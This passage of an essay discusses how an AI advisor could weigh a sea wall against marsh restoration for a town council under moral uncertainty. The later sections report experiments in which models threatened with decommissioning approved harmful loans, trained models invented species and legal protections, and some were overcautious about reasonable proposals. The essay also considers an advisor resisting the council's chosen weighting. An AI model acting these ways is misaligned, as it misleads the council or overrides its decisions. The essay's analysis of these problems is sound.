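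It is hard to say where the 20% should come from, or who could tell the council what a hectare would be worth if ecocentrism were true. Rolston and Taylor never gave a price. An advisor that uses this method should therefore show its credences and also report the 37,500 euros, which doesn't depend on them.

### Whether the views share a unit

The calculation assumed that 1.5 million euros matters equally on both views. This is reasonable if the views differ only about what counts. MacAskill and colleagues compare two utilitarians, one who counts only human welfare and one who also counts animal welfare. Both utilitarians agree about the value of a human life, which gives them a common unit. Similarly, public money can be the common unit for two people who agree about how much it matters but disagree about whether marshes matter.

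Taylor's view is harder to include because his principles rank some options above others without giving amounts. For views that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues assign points based on each option's position in the ranking. For views that give amounts but share no unit, they rescale the amounts to vary equally on each view. If we apply either method to the wall and the marsh alone, the gap between them is the same size on every view. The advisor then always follows the view with the higher credence, so it recommends the wall by 80 to 20 even if a hectare is worth a billion euros on the other view. The figure of 187,500 is therefore useful only if the council accepts that the two views share a unit.

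### Forty billion billion bacteria

A common unit can produce absurd results of its own. A gram of marsh mud can hold around a billion bacteria, so the top ten centimetres of a 40-hectare marsh could hold about 40 billion billion. Suppose the advisor gives a 1% chance to the view that every organism counts and, on that view, values each bacterium at a millionth of a cent. The bacteria would then add 4 billion euros to the marsh's side of the comparison, outweighing everything else in it.

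This also doesn't clearly favour the marsh, since the soil in the fields is full of bacteria too. If the two sites differ by just 1%, the difference is worth 40 million euros, more than 25 times the 1.5 million at stake. The town's choice would then depend on which soil contains slightly more bacteria, which nobody has measured.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar problem that Brian Hedden raised about human populations. In his example, someone is unsure whether total or average happiness matters. On one natural way of comparing the two views, she should support quadrupling the world's population while halving average happiness, unless she is more than 99.99999999% sure that the average is what matters.

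Giving zero credence to views with such enormous stakes would be an easy solution, but MacAskill and colleagues reject it for views with infinite stakes because no evidence could then ever change our minds. They point out that a tiny chance of a vast outcome causes the same problem when we are uncertain about facts, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory answer there either.

An advisor could also assume that all the views roughly agree on what a whole healthy marsh is worth, and disagree only about which parts of it have that value. The bacteria then can't outweigh everything else. But the main reason to compare the views this way is that it gives a sensible answer, and any credence left on the original comparison lets the billions of bacteria outweigh everything else again. For now, an advisor probably has to leave bacteria out and tell the council it has done so. Anthropic asks Claude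 to use judgement when it is morally uncertain, which should prevent recommendations based on counting bacteria, though a council can check a sum more easily than a judgement.

### Values that resist a price

Some residents who have thought about it will still refuse to put a price on a hectare of marsh. They may believe that its value can't be measured in money.

MacAskill and colleagues distinguish mild and radical versions of this belief. On the mild version, people can make some comparisons but not others. Someone may be unable to rank an excellent career as a clarinettist against an excellent career as a philosopher, yet still prefer being an outstanding clarinettist to being a mediocre philosopher. An advisor can handle this by using a range of values. If councillors can agree only that a hectare is worth somewhere between 20,000 and 60,000 euros, the break-even figure of 37,500 falls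 inside the range and neither scheme is better. If they agree on 50,000 to 90,000, the marsh is the better choice at every figure in the range, so they don't need to narrow it.

On the radical version, people can never trade one kind of value for another. MacAskill and colleagues find this implausible. If one person's wellbeing could never be compared with another's, people would have no reason to save a hundred lives rather than cure someone else's headache.

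Globaia's *Earth is the training distribution* gives another objection to a common scale, that the biosphere isn't one value among many because nobody could have preferences without it. This is a good reason not to trade away the whole biosphere. But people would still have preferences if the town built the wall, so the objection doesn't rule out comparing 40 hectares of marsh with 1.5 million euros.

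For residents who find it insulting to price a marsh, the advisor can list the effects in their own units, such as euros, hectares and nesting pairs, and leave out the total. The council still has to choose. A resident can vote to spend 1.5 million euros on the marsh without believing that is its price, or vote against it, perhaps because the town also needs a clinic, without believing the marsh is worth less.

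### Refusing to recommend some losses

A stricter advisor would decline to recommend certain options, however much money they saved. If the cheapest route for the wall crossed the old marsh, it might write: "I won't recommend this route because it would destroy a habitat that nobody can recreate. Here is the cheapest route that avoids the marsh, and what the detour would cost." Such a rule probably wouldn't apply to the choice between the wall on the mudflat and the new marsh, so the advisor would still need another way to compare them.

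The rule suits people who think money can't make up for some losses. They include defenders of strong sustainability, whose reasons may be entirely about human needs. Cohen would accept the rule only in part, since he allowed exceptions. Where the law protects a habitat, the advisor should follow the law with or without this rule.

The difficulty is deciding where to set the limit. *An Ecological Constitution for Artificial Intelligence* (Rogers, 2026) proposes making planetary boundaries mandatory constraints on AI. These boundaries are scientists' estimates of how far people can safely disturb the Earth's main systems, and the paper cites a finding that people have already crossed seven of the nine. If the advisor must reject anything that adds pressure on a crossed boundary, it may have to reject both the wall, because making concrete releases carbon dioxide, and the marsh, because the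 diggers burn diesel. If it must reject only actions large enough to matter to the whole planet, the rule will never apply to a coastal town. A useful limit for this shore would have to specify particular habitats.

Models may also fail to refuse when they should. Rogers tested his model with a proposal to treat 50,000 hectares of Californian shrubland with herbicide sprayed from the air and a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population. The proposal described this as good for biodiversity. The model explained the risks well but didn't refuse, and Rogers concluded that a separate program should check every recommendation against formal rules. Such a program would apply the same rules to everyone, but something still has to translate the engineer's description into the terms the rules use. If a language model records a dune as "sandy ground with grass", the program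 will approve bulldozing it. People may not agree on when a rule applies either. When Rogers, Claude and Gemini scored the model's answers, some of their worst disagreements were about whether it had detected harmful framing.

Anthropic notes that fixed rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Suppose the only route that protects 200 houses crosses a corner of the old marsh. If an advisor refuses to recommend it, the council has to plan the route without help, and the marsh may still be lost. An exception for human lives would solve this, but anyone who wanted to bury a marsh could then claim that lives were at stake.

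### Training a lasting disposition

A developer who expects users to argue their way around any rule might prefer to change the model itself. *Constraining the Technosphere* (2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, objects that the main alignment methods aim at human preferences and treat the biosphere's health as secondary. Korecki's *Biospheric AI* discusses only hypothetical designs for an alternative. *EigenBench* (2025) wrote a constitution from eight principles of deep ecology, a philosophy that holds that nonhuman life has value of its own, but used it to compare models' values rather than to train models.

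For *Teach reality, not ethics*, Northen and Wang had a model rewrite 934 cases from research papers as texts about decisions, then trained five open models further on these texts. None of the texts treats human absence or hardship as good, and in some of them the cheaper option is the right choice. They also tested trained models on a case in which children would go hungry that night unless the model drew on an ecologically damaging source of food. Every trained model tested on this case fed the children.

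In the loan test, both versions of the Qwen model faced decommissioning if they approved too few proposals. The untrained version turned down only 16% of the harmful ones, while the trained version turned down 72%. When Northen and Wang also told both to sound environmentally conscious but base their decisions on the numbers, the untrained version turned down 4% and the trained version 53%. The test used only one pair of models, and the researchers can't rule out that further training on another subject would have had a similar effect.

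The trained advisor's first message to the town might look much like any other advisor's. It might differ if the council had considered the habitat, valued it at 20,000 euros a hectare, and asked for a recommendation on that basis. The correct recommendation would then be the wall, which comes out 700,000 euros ahead. An advisor that treats the instruction as pressure to resist might keep recommending the marsh. That would please people who expect most councils to undervalue nature, and those who worry about AI systems acting without supervision. It would trouble people who think the council should set the weight. It might not satisfy even a biocentrist, because the training doesn't teach models that living systems matter for their own sake.

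The training can also make an advisor's ordinary work less reliable. Judges flagged invented details, such as species names, legal protections and consultations that never happened, in about a quarter of the trained model's answers, compared with about a sixth of the untrained model's. If the town's advisor reported a rare tern that nobody had seen, the council might spend 1.5 million euros protecting it. The judges also flagged the trained model as too cautious about reasonable proposals roughly three times as often as the untrained one.

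The council would find it hard to tell how a developer had trained its advisor. Northen and Wang tried three scores on their own models, and none correctly ranked the models by how heavily they had been trained. They have also stopped using their earlier measure of stated preference for biological over synthetic solutions, because its results were reversed for one model and they never showed that it predicted behaviour. But whatever the advisor has been trained to prefer, the council can work out the break-even weight with simple arithmetic, as long as the costs and the hectares come from its own engineer.
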